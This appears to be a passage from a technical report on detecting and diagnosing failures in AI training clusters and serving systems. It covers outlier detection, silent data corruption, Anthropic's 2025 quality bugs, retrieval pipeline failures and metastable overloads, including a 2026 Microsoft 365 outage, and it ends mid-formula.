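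*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a system that checks each machine every few seconds without putting any load on its GPUs. The table compares its detection times with those of a system that relies on timers and the job's overall speed.

| What goes wrong | With frequent checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system's core fails | 2 seconds | About 10 minutes |
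| A GPU disappears or its driver hangs | 10 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| A GPU overheats | 10 seconds | Once several training steps have run slowly |
| A network card crashes | 30 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| A network switch goes down | 60 seconds | About 10 minutes |

The times in the middle column mostly reflect how often the system runs each check, so they apply only if the check works. The time for the switch is twice that for the network card because ByteRobust waits for two missed responses in a row. Network equipment often recovers by itself, and a single missed response is weak evidence.

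Checks miss some failures, so it helps to have several that overlap. Meta runs its checks every five minutes. When the link between a server and one of its GPUs failed on the larger cluster, the GPU had not logged the matching error code in 57% of cases. An operator who watched only the GPU's own error codes would have missed those failures.

Adding a check can also make a cluster look less reliable. In spring 2024 Meta began checking whether servers could still reach their file storage, and storage problems promptly became a leading cause of recorded failures, though they had probably been there all along. Plots of failures over time should therefore mark when new checks began, as Kokolis and colleagues do.

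The machine that reports an error is often not the one at fault. If one machine is stuck loading data, the others wait for it, and eventually a healthy machine reports that communication has timed out. An engineer who takes that message literally will start by inspecting the network.

### Comparing machines that should behave alike

A fixed limit on each measurement works poorly in training because normal values depend on the job. Deng and colleagues give the example of a GPU at 70°C, which is suspiciously hot if its clock runs at 1,350 megahertz but ordinary at 1,800. But machines in the same training job do nearly the same work at the same time. If one runs at 70°C while the rest stay at 55°C, it probably has a problem, whatever temperature is normal for that job.

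Their detector, Minder, applies this idea to one measurement at a time, starting with those that have been most informative in past faults. It takes a reading from every machine each second and uses a small neural network to smooth out noise in short stretches of the data. It then calculates how far each machine's readings lie from those of every other machine. If *v*ᵢ stands for the smoothed readings of machine *i*, its total distance from the rest is

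*D*ᵢ = Σⱼ |*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ|

Suppose five machines have readings of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 60. The differences between the last machine's reading and the other four add up to 200, while the totals for the other machines are between 52 and 55. Minder rescales these totals so that one threshold suits jobs of any size. The section on alarms covers how to choose that threshold. Minder raises an alert only if the same machine stays the outlier for four minutes, because brief fluctuations are common and usually harmless.

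The comparison works only on a measurement that still differs between machines. In one 128-machine job, an internal link in a single machine slowed from 6.4 to 4 gigabits per second. Because the machines work in step, network traffic fell on all of them, from 6.5 to 4.9 gigabits per second, and comparing traffic would have shown nothing unusual. But only the faulty machine was sending large numbers of "pause" packets, which signal other equipment to stop sending data for a moment. Even with measurements from four engineering teams, finding the machine by hand took 40 minutes and cost about $1,700 in GPU time.

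No single measurement reveals every fault. The table shows the share of cases in which each measurement was abnormal, for four of the fault types that Deng and colleagues studied.

| Fault | Share of all faults | Processor use | GPU use | Pause packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (ECC) error | 38.9% | 80% | 66% | 9% |
| Program error on the GPU | 14.6% | 62% | 57% | 19% |
| Slow internal link | 6.6% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
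| Unreachable machine | 6.0% | 47% | 63% | 0% |

With more GPU measurements, Minder found more of the faults but also raised more false alarms, so adding every available measurement doesn't solve the problem either.

Minder's evaluation used faults from nine months of real jobs, with the first three months for training its neural networks and the rest for testing. Precision, the share of alarms that were right, was 90.4%. Recall, the share of faults that it caught, was 88.3%. A standard statistical method for finding outliers reached 78.8% precision and 76.7% recall. The test set included only faults for which engineers could later confirm the guilty machine, and these may have been easier to detect than average. Precision in daily use also depends on how often Minder raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. With two faults a day and a run every eight minutes, precision would fall below 90%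 if Minder raised more than about one false alarm in 950 runs.

The 3.6-second reaction time that the paper highlights is only how long one run takes. Since the outlier must persist for four minutes and the next run may be up to eight minutes away, an alert arrives between 4 and 12 minutes after the fault first shows. Most abnormal readings lasted more than five minutes before the job halted. If one lasted six minutes, the alert would come before the halt only a quarter of the time. Minder is therefore better at identifying the faulty machine than at warning that a job will stop. This is still useful, because finding the machine by hand took more than half an hour on average and sometimes took days.

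Minder is weakest at detecting faults that hit many machines at once. When a network switch restarts, 32 machines can go offline together, and the effects spread to the rest of the job too fast for once-a-second readings to capture. Such cases made up less than 1% of the total, and the switch has its own alarm. In an experiment on four machines, two of which were deliberately slowed, Minder identified both from readings taken every millisecond, though few operators collect data that often. Any method that compares similar machines can miss common-cause failures, because if all the machines have the same defect, none looks unusual.

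ByteRobust compares what the programs are doing instead of how the hardware behaves. When a job hangs, ByteRobust collects a stack trace from each process, which lists the functions the process is running. Most healthy machines in a hung job are waiting at the same point, so ByteRobust groups identical traces and treats the largest groups as healthy. If a job slows down instead of hanging, ByteRobust repeats the comparison every ten seconds for five rounds and picks the set of machines with the most outliers.

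The system then removes every machine in the affected part of the job without trying to identify the faulty ones. In one case it removed six machines after a hang, and several days of tests later showed that two of them had defective GPUs. In ByteDance's largest jobs it typically removes eight machines when only one or two are faulty. That is a precision of 25% at best, but a job of that size has about 1,200 machines, and removing a few good ones wastes much less machine time than leaving the rest idle. This method dealt with 24 incidents in two long production jobs. A detector with poor precision can therefore be good enough if acting on a false alarm wastes little machine time.

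Operators can also compare machines over weeks. At Meta, some servers passed every health check but kept causing jobs to fail. Kokolis and colleagues called these servers lemon nodes and searched 28 days of records for them, using signals such as the number of repair tickets, distinct GPU error codes, and failed jobs on each server. They found 40, more than 85% of which then failed a hardware test. Many researchers who used the cluster had told the scheduler to avoid particular servers, but those servers weren't much more likely to fail.

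After Meta removed the lemons, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. Some of that improvement may have had other causes, because the clusters' overall failure rate varied as much as sevenfold over the year. But removing the lemons plausibly helped, since they made up only 1.2% of the larger cluster's servers but affected 13% of its daily jobs. Their effect was so wide partly because a server that has just crashed a job is free to receive another.

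Repeated restarts are also worth monitoring because they disrupt healthy jobs. One high-priority job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, and the scheduler interrupted other jobs 548 times to make room for it. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that such interruptions account for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on the larger cluster. An alarm on the third or fourth restart would have been easy to build.

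### Silent data corruption

Sometimes a chip computes a wrong result and reports no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes in memory don't catch mistakes in the calculation itself. During training, the machines average their proposed changes to the model at every step, so one corrupted contribution immediately changes the model on all of them.

The visible signs of corrupted calculations are ambiguous. Wan and colleagues watch for a NaN result ("not a number", which a computer produces when a calculation has no valid answer) and for a fivefold jump in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Bad data and programming mistakes can also produce these signs, and small calculation errors may not, because models tolerate a fair amount of noise in training. Of roughly 55,000 incidents at ByteDance in three months, 148 involved a NaN. Those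 148 could have had any of these causes, and nobody knows how many corrupted calculations left no trace.

A suspect chip can pass a diagnostic test and still be faulty. In ByteDance's experience, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the faulty GPUs. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is corrupting data, and the tool finds nothing. Even if the tool never raises a false alarm, the chance is still 0.15/0.65, or about 23%.

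A more sensitive test again compares machines that should behave alike. Every machine runs one training step of the same small model, with the same starting values and the same input, and the results must match to the last bit. Any machine with a different result is faulty, so nobody needs to know the right answer in advance.

If that also finds nothing, ByteRobust reruns a reduced version of the real job on groups of machines. For example, 24 machines numbered 0 to 23 first form six groups of four neighbours, and the error appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. In the second round, the system groups the machines by their remainder after division by six, and the error appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Only machine 13 is in both groups. This takes two rounds instead of 24 separate tests, but it assumes that only one machine is at fault and that the error recurs in each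 round. Neither is certain, and one corrupting GPU was found only after more than eight hours of tests.

As a result, corruption is slow to resolve even after someone notices it. Incidents that began with a NaN took 71 minutes to fix on average, compared with ten seconds for an ordinary GPU memory error. But only 1.23% of failures in 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs needed the two-round procedure, while a restart alone resolved 23%.

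It is unclear how much silent corruption matters elsewhere. Kokolis and colleagues left it out of their analysis and say it rarely led to complaints from Meta's researchers. This is weak evidence that the problem is minor, since people seldom complain about errors they can't see.

Software can corrupt training just as quietly. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line mistake in a widely used training library that made it miscalculate updates to the model. The loss kept falling and the results seemed to improve. Nobody noticed the mistake until a contributor compared the code with a published specification.

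Diagnostic tools can also cause problems. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to the NVIDIA tool, which had removed a setting that held the GPUs at a fixed speed. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, treat monitoring as a layer of an AI system that can fail, alongside hardware, data and models.

### Silent degradation and Anthropic's three bugs

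The hardest failure to notice above the hardware level is silent degradation, in which a service answers every request on time but its answers get worse. Ordinary health checks all still pass because they measure whether a server responds, how fast it responds and how often it returns an error code, and a fluent wrong answer looks the same as a right one on all three.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three separate bugs lowered the quality of answers from its Claude models between early August and mid-September 2025.

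From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing misrouted many more. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some customers got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

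On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers began to corrupt the text of answers. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or code might contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third bug affected how the models chose each token (a word or part of a word) from the most probable candidates. Anthropic found those candidates with a fast, approximate method that sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

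Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the three bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final answer may miss it. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the reports looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

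This kind of test can also miss a bug that affects few requests, because the score varies by chance. Suppose an operator sends the same 1,000 test prompts every day, the model normally gets 800 right, and an affected request is 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests then lowers the score by an average of 1.6 right answers, while chance alone can easily change it by 12 or 13 from one day to the next. If the bug affects 16% of requests, the average drop is 32, which would probably stand out. To see the smaller effect equally clearly, the operator would need almost 400,000 prompts.

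Running the same prompts on each group of servers separately would be far more effective. On these assumptions, the wrongly used servers would score about 600 instead of 800, and a few dozen prompts might be enough to raise suspicion. This applies Minder's principle to answers instead of temperatures. The prompts would have to arrive as customers' requests do, because a test sent straight to the right servers can't reveal a routing error. Anthropic says it will now run quality tests continuously on its production systems for this reason. It has also added a test for unexpected characters, which takes little computation and would probably have caught the text corruption before release.

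The signal came from customer reports, which began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual complaints until late in the month. It fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, and needed two more weeks to deploy the fix everywhere. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company was still adding to its list of affected models on 12 September. Complaints can reveal a problem that no test covers, but they are slow. Comparing their timing with a log of recent changes would help to find the cause, and doing so on 29 August might have saved several days.

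A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) reports that three changes to the product had each affected a different share of users on a different schedule. The models and the API through which other companies' software uses them were unchanged, so a test that sent prompts to the API would have detected no problem.

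One of the three problems was caused by a deliberate change. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March to make the product faster, after internal tests showed only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. Another problem was a bug from 26 March. Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, quotes the company's explanation that Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but kept clearing it on every later turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts a new session for each prompt would never trigger that bug. The third problem, which concerned restrictions in the product's instructions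 to the model, was also gone by 20 April.

Both episodes suggest that test prompts should reflect how customers use the system, including long sessions and pauses. Tracking more than one measure of quality also helps. Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five rounds of testing while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

Bajaj distinguishes failures that nobody could have detected with the signals available from those for which a suitable check existed but nobody had installed it. Most failures in Bajaj's collection of deployed systems are of the second kind. Of 36 public incidents that readers can verify, 53% were silent. That share deserves little weight because it is the work of one independent researcher, it draws partly on court cases, which tend to concern harm that went unnoticed for a long time, and the classification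 counts some types of failure as silent by definition.

### Checks between components

Many AI services combine a model with other software, and the service can fail even when each part works correctly. In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a search component finds documents relevant to a question and the model writes an answer from them. If the search starts to return irrelevant documents, the model will usually still write a fluent answer.

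The search typically works with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It compares a question *a* with a document *b* by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos *θ* = (*a* · *b*)/(|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity of the documents it returns is a cheap signal that operators can record for every request. It shows only that a document resembles the question, so it would not catch a document that is relevant but false, or one that an attacker has written to match.

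Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, describe a company whose scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model while questions were still embedded with the old one. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The service kept answering from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained. An alarm set at 0.62, the threshold Paul and Nandy use in their experiments, would have sounded within the first few requests.

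The example comes from a collection of 150 incidents, the broadest attempt so far to measure how long such failures last. Public records of 12 open-source projects supplied 97 of the incidents, and companies' private reports supplied the other 53. Each incident involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or required an engineer to respond. Two researchers independently sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes and agreed closely after two rounds of discussion.

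The modes fall into five groups. Retrieval problems account for 25% of the incidents, including 11% from out-of-date or mismatched document indexes. Problems with the generated text account for 21%, tools for 19%, orchestration (the software that coordinates the steps) for 19%, and mismatched data formats between components for 16%. Many of the failures spread. In eight of ten incidents with a slow tool, the tool cut the whole system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes.

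Silent degradation occurred in 51% of the incidents. On average, silent failures took 4.2 days to detect, about 500 times as long as the 12 minutes for crashes.

Paul and Nandy then tested five safeguards by fault injection, causing faults on purpose to see how a system responds. They built a six-component system and created 23 faults, one for each failure mode. They ran each fault 100 times with a given safeguard and 100 times without it.

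| Safeguard | What it does | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops using a component after 5 errors in 30 seconds and returns a fallback | A failure reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8 | Under 2 milliseconds |
| Quality gate | Tests the content that passes between components | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 milliseconds per request |
| Isolation | Gives each component its own memory and connections | Affected 28% of requests, down from 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
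| Semantic validator | Checks that an output makes sense for the question | Caught 81% of errors in meaning | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
| Typed interface | Checks the format of data at each boundary | 92% fewer failures from mismatched formats | 5 to 15 milliseconds per boundary |

Systems with at least three of the safeguards recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring, a reduction of 71%. Paul and Nandy point out that their baseline is weak because it doesn't even retry failed requests after a growing delay, which most production teams do. They also acknowledge that the companies' reports came from a small number of organisations, that two software frameworks dominate the open-source incidents, and that one six-component system can't represent much larger ones.

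A more serious problem with the recovery times is that the injected faults must have been much easier to notice than real ones. In the real incidents, a silent failure took 4.2 days just to detect, yet the experimental system recovered from its faults in under half an hour even without the safeguards. The 71% is therefore weak evidence about silent degradation. The 73% figure for quality gates probably also overstates how well they work, since the same researchers chose both the faults and the checks. Repeating a fault 100 times shows that the result is stable for that fault, but not that the gate would catch a different one.

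Some of Paul and Nandy's details are inconsistent. They say that 22% of the incidents involved outputs with a valid format but a wrong meaning, which health checks could not detect. By their own definition, all of these should also count as silent degradation, yet they report that only 11% of incidents showed more than one of their three recurring patterns. In their opening example, a change in how an index normalised its embeddings altered the cosine similarities. Normalising usually means rescaling a vector's length, which the formula above divides out, so the change could not have altered the similarities unless the software was calculating something else.

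In the oddest case, a confidence threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs. The two values then failed an equality test, and the system silently dropped 23% of its results. But Python and TypeScript, the languages involved, normally store such numbers in double precision, where neighbouring values near 0.85 are about 0.0000000000000001 apart. The two numbers differ by a tenth of that, so the computer stores them as the same value and the test would have passed. Either something else caused the failure or the story changed in the retelling. Paul and Nandy nevertheless cite the incident as a failure that typed interfaces would prevent.

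These errors are a reason to distrust the exact percentages, particularly those from the private reports, which outsiders can't check. The gap between days and minutes is easier to believe, because Anthropic's account shows the same thing on a larger scale. The 4.2-day figure is probably too short, because the collection includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed and explained.

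## Recognising an overload that sustains itself

In the clinic example, a seized cooling pump eventually stopped all three groups of GPU servers. Suppose an engineer replaces the pump and restarts group A. Because no other group is running, group A receives all 240 requests arriving each second. It can handle only 100, so it stops again. The same happens to whichever group the engineer restarts first. The overload continues after the pump is replaced, even though the three groups together could handle 300 requests a second.

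Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its trigger has gone, because the system's own reactions sustain it. They describe such failures as much easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and leave open how to build systems that can withstand metastable failures nobody has seen before.

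### Stable, vulnerable and failed

The framework has three states. In the stable state, the load is low enough for the system to recover from a temporary overload by itself. In the vulnerable state, the system handles its normal load without trouble, but a large enough trigger would start a metastable failure. In the failed state, the system is permanently overloaded and does almost no useful work. It stays in this state because the overload creates extra work, which prolongs the overload.

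*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which is a fast store of recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the whole system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache is emptied, all 3,000 requests a second go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The cache refills only as the database answers, so if those answers arrive too late to be used, the cache stays nearly empty and the overload continues.

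The operator could stay in the stable state by never accepting more than 300 requests a second, but that would give up nine-tenths of the traffic. Bronson and colleagues pointed out that many operators choose to stay in the vulnerable state constantly, since the stable state wastes so much capacity. An alarm for the vulnerable state would sound almost constantly, so it is more useful to know how large a trigger the system can withstand.

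### The arithmetic of retries

Many programs send a request again if they don't get an answer in time. Suppose a server can answer 1,000 requests a second, and its customers' software waits five seconds for an answer before resending the request. If the server falls more than five seconds behind, it still works through requests that the software has given up on, and those answers are wasted.

The server can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800, so it keeps up. If it freezes for four seconds, 3,200 requests pile up. It then clears the queue in 16 seconds, and every answer arrives in time. If it freezes for six seconds, 4,800 new requests pile up, along with 800 retries of requests sent in the first second. A new request now has to wait behind 5,600 others, which takes 5.6 seconds and exceeds the timeout. From then on, every request times out and is sent twice, which raises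 demand to 1,600 a second. The queue grows by 600 a second while the server runs at full speed on requests that have already timed out, and the overload doesn't end on its own.

To recover, the server needs the total number of attempts to fall below 1,000 a second. Each new request produces two attempts, so there must be fewer than 500 new requests a second. Every load between 500 and 1,000 is therefore vulnerable. More generally, let *C* be the capacity, *L* the number of new requests a second and *r* the number of retries for each. When every attempt fails, the server receives *L*(1 + *r*) attempts a second, and the queue shrinks only if

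*L* < *C*/(1 + *r*)

With three retries the limit is 250, and with five it is 167. Retries in different layers multiply, so if an app, an agent and a load balancer each retry once, a single request can become eight attempts, and the limit falls to 125. Waiting longer between attempts helps with a short burst, but in a lasting overload each request still produces the same number of attempts.

Recovery is slow if the operator cuts new requests to only just below the limit. Suppose the queue has grown by 600 requests a second for 100 seconds, reaching 60,000. If the operator cuts new requests to 490 a second, the server receives 980 attempts a second and can clear only 20 a second from the backlog, so clearing it could take 50 minutes. At 400 new requests a second, it would take at most five minutes.

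### What public incident reports show

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures. They looked for a temporary trigger, a process that multiplied the work, and repairs such as a deliberate cut in load. They describe 21 failures in an article and report 22, at 11 organisations, in the abstract of their conference paper. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure each account for four of the 21.

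| What they counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Triggered by engineers' errors or undetected bugs | About 45% |
| Triggered by a jump in load | About 35% |
| Had more than one trigger | 45% |
| Sustained by retries | 11 failures, just over half |
| Engineers cut the load directly to recover | Over 55% |
| Length of outage | 1.5 to 73.5 hours, most often 4 to 10 |

Although there are only 21 of these failures, they account for a large share of the worst outages, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in a decade. The percentages are less reliable, because many reports gave little detail. The researchers had to use their judgement, and they marked several cases as doubtful. The figure for cutting load is also partly circular, because that repair was one of the signs they used to find the failures.

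Public reports rarely include the measurements that would show a feedback loop sustaining an overload. Huang and colleagues used internal data from Twitter, where a test of one of the company's main services at peak load caused a metastable failure. The load peaked 48 minutes into the recording, and the share of successful requests began to fall. Operators cut the load at 83 minutes and again at 106. After the second cut, the load was more than 20% lower than before the test, but the success rate was still falling. It returned to an acceptable level only after they restarted the service.

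The loop involved garbage collection, in which a program frees memory it no longer needs. A longer queue meant more objects in memory, so garbage collection took more processor time, which slowed the requests and made the queue longer still. The researchers estimated the queue with Little's law, by which the average number of requests in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. After the second cut, the system held over 50% more requests than before the test, even though over 20% fewer were arriving. Each request was therefore taking at least 1.5/0.8 ≈ 1.9 times as long as before, although an operator who looked only at the load would have thought the overload was easing.

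The team then reproduced the loop in a small Java program and froze the program for different lengths of time. At high request rates, even a short freeze caused a lasting failure, but at low rates the program usually recovered unless the freeze was very long. More memory made the program less vulnerable, but it could still fail in this way.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 and 13 November 2026

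The November 2026 outage of Microsoft's email began in the networking gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online (the email service) and many other Microsoft 365 products. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (final version, 20 November 2026), a latent defect made these servers unresponsive under increased load. Reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams (Microsoft's chat and meeting service), and the North American traffic peak together exposed the defect. Microsoft says this combination was within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect.

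The defect came from a Windows fix written only for these servers. It caused lock contention, which iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains as many tasks queueing for the same shared resource. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president who posted a summary of the preliminary report on 16 November, said the contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores. He added, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

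The table combines times from Kehoe, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*, El Cronista (2026), Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's *Microsoft знайшла причину масштабного збою* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Microsoft starts to roll out the fix, which runs for over three months without trouble |
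| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that serves Exchange Online |
| 16:03 | Monitoring detects widespread connection failures |
| 16:20 | Official start of the impact on customers |
| About 17:30 | US complaints begin to climb on Downdetector |
| 18:25 | US complaints peak at about 14,000 a minute |
| 19:20 | Engineers conclude that the problem is missing servers, not a traffic spike |
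| 13 November, 00:30 | Engineers find the cause |
| 07:20 | Engineers begin to install a correction |
| 14:17 | Webmail works normally worldwide |
| 16:10 | Official end of the impact |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

RBC-Ukraine gives the 16:03 alert without a time zone, but it is probably UTC, since the later times in the same article match Microsoft's.

A routing problem in the eastern United States caused timeouts, so Teams automatically switched to another gateway, as its designers intended. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was already out of service. About 15 hours later, as American offices reached their busiest period, servers began to hang. Traffic management sent their users to servers that still worked, which increased the load on those servers and made them hang too. In less than two hours, over 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

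Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to the other gateway and recovered earlier than Exchange Online, which could not move "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted by Office Watch. The outage also caused errors in the connectors that OpenAI's and Anthropic's products use to read Microsoft 365 data, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Kehoe counts more than 7.7 million complaints about Microsoft in the 60 hours after the outage began, the most for any outage on Downdetector since one at AWS in October 2025.

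Restarting was difficult because, much as in the clinic example, each server that came back received a flood of waiting traffic and hung again. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from the network-monitoring firm Kentik, also attributes the delay in recovery to repeated connection attempts by customers' software. Microsoft's automated recovery wasn't built for a failure on this scale, and its usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly reverse one that was months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the correction, restart it again and put it back. iTnews reports that they did this in large blocks, sometimes more than half a region at once.

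#### Where the accounts differ

Microsoft's explanation changed over the eight days after the outage began. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes an early post in which Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade and a recent network change, without mentioning the July defect. Three later differences matter more for learning from the event.

| Point | Lamanna and the preliminary report | The final report, as Microsoft and IBTimes UK describe it |
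|---|---|---|
| Why 14% of capacity was offline | An unrelated issue the day before | Planned maintenance to install a new version |
| What "over 80%" refers to | The gateway's servers | The gateway's North American servers |
| How the failure spread to other regions | Isolation between parts of the gateway failed because of "a separate issue" | North American capacity ran out and traffic moved to other regions |

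The two accounts of the spread may describe the same thing, if the safeguard that failed was the one meant to stop traffic moving between regions. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), written after the final report, still lists a failed containment mechanism. It also says Microsoft plans to shrink its failure zones, partition the gateway's capacity and change how Teams switches gateways.

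By Microsoft's times, the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Infoblox puts it at almost 18 hours, from 17:35 to around 11:20 the next morning. Some difference is expected, because a drop in total traffic is hard to see while only some connections fail. Microsoft did not notify customers until about 20 minutes after widespread impact began, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

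#### Was it a metastable failure?

The evidence mostly suggests that the overload sustained itself. Engineers began installing the fix at 2:20 a.m. New York time, long after the American peak that started the failure had passed. Restarted servers still hung because there was a backlog and few other servers to share it. However, a hung server stays hung until someone restarts it, so part of the outage would have lasted for hours even without a loop. A bug was also central to this failure, whereas Huang and colleagues say that the root cause of a metastable failure is not a specific bug. But they count undetected bugs among the triggers, and the gateway's inability to restart under its normal load fits their description of a metastable failure.

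The July fix doesn't look like one of the rushed security patches that Senator Warner suggested had caused that week's failures. Microsoft installed it gradually over several weeks and then ran it for months.

#### What Microsoft could have seen beforehand

Microsoft could see that 14% of its capacity was offline, that Teams had moved, and that American traffic would peak in the afternoon as it does every working day, but not the defect, the load at which servers would hang, or that the barriers between regions would fail. A log of recent changes, which might have helped with Anthropic's routing error, would have listed the maintenance and the Teams move but not the July fix. The component also had a longer history of failures. According to IBTimes UK, an internal memo quotes Lamanna as saying that it had experienced "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures".

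Each of the visible conditions could have seemed safe on its own, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose 100 servers run at 70% of their capacity. If 14 go offline, the other 86 run at 70/0.86 = 81%. If traffic rises by 12% while all 100 are working, they run at 70 × 1.12 = 78%. If both happen, the remaining servers run at 78.4/0.86 = 91%. If servers hang at 90%, a team that checked each change separately would approve both, even though together they would make the servers hang. Only the 14% figure comes from the real outage.

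When the first of the 86 servers hangs, the load on the rest rises to 92%. Once eight have hung, the remaining 78 are over 100% and would be overloaded even without the defect. Recovery is harder because at least 88 servers must be running at once to carry all the traffic at less than 90% load. With 50 running, the operator would have to hold back 43% of the traffic, not counting the backlog and retries.

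### Predicting the vulnerable region

Searching for dangerous combinations by overloading the real system is impractical because each test is slow and there are far too many settings to try. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) combine four methods, using the faster ones to decide where to apply the slower ones. Most of the team worked at AWS, and Isaacs also worked on the earlier study with Huang.

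In the worked example, a server can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Customers' software waits five seconds and retries up to five times, and the queue holds 150 requests. By the usual standard of queueing theory, this system is comfortably stable because it uses only half its capacity. But by the retry formula, it would recover from a complete failure only if the load were below 10/6, or about 1.7, requests a second.

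The method that needs the least computation is a Markov chain, a model that lists the states a system can be in and the probability of moving from each to the next. Here a state consists of two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each state to the most likely next one. When both numbers are small, the arrows lead back to an empty queue. When the queue is longer than about 40 and at least 30 requests are waiting to be retried, they lead to a long queue that doesn't clear. The model takes seconds to run, so an engineer can try thousands of settings.

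Next, the researchers check the most interesting settings with a simulation that follows individual requests and takes minutes to run. They gave the simulated server 5 requests a second for five minutes, 15 for ten minutes, and then 5 again for half an hour. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests but never did when it had room for 150, even though a longer queue looks like extra protection against a surge. This is probably because of how long requests wait. By simple division, a request at the back of a full queue of 150 waits about 15 seconds, three times as long as the customer's software does, whereas with a queue of 35 it waits about 3.5 seconds and the answer is still useful.

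The third method, emulation, runs a stripped-down service on the same kind of infrastructure as the real one. The service receives real network requests but pauses for a random time instead of doing any work. Emulation takes hours and includes effects that the simulation leaves out, such as how the operating system divides processor time. The emulated server failed in the same way, although retries made up a 20% higher share of its requests than in the simulation, and the researchers hadn't yet found the cause. Finally, engineers test the real system with the settings that the models predict will break it. Isaacs and colleagues say the earlier results have little practical value until such a test confirms them.

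Isaacs and colleagues have not shown that this method works for large systems. Their published example has one server doing one thing at a time, and the largest simulation they mention has three interdependent services, whereas Microsoft's gateway has thousands of separate units of capacity. The Markov chain also becomes less accurate as retries multiply, which is when an operator most needs it, and they had not finished correcting it with data from the simulation. They say they are already using the method to advise teams at AWS, but they don't report how often its predictions were right. They still listed accurate prediction of triggers and recovery times as a next step.

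The method also might not have predicted Microsoft's outage. A model requires measurements of how long a server takes to handle a request under each load. If those measurements had come from Microsoft's test machines, which had fewer cores, the model would also have missed the defect. A model built with measurements from the newest machines at 90% load might have revealed it, but those measurements would probably have revealed it without a model.

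### What to measure

The retry calculation leads to a simple threshold for the retry share, the proportion of all incoming requests that are repeats. The queue starts to grow when new requests and retries together exceed capacity. At that point the retries number *C* − *L*, so their share is

(*C* − *L*)/*C* = 1 − *L*/*C*

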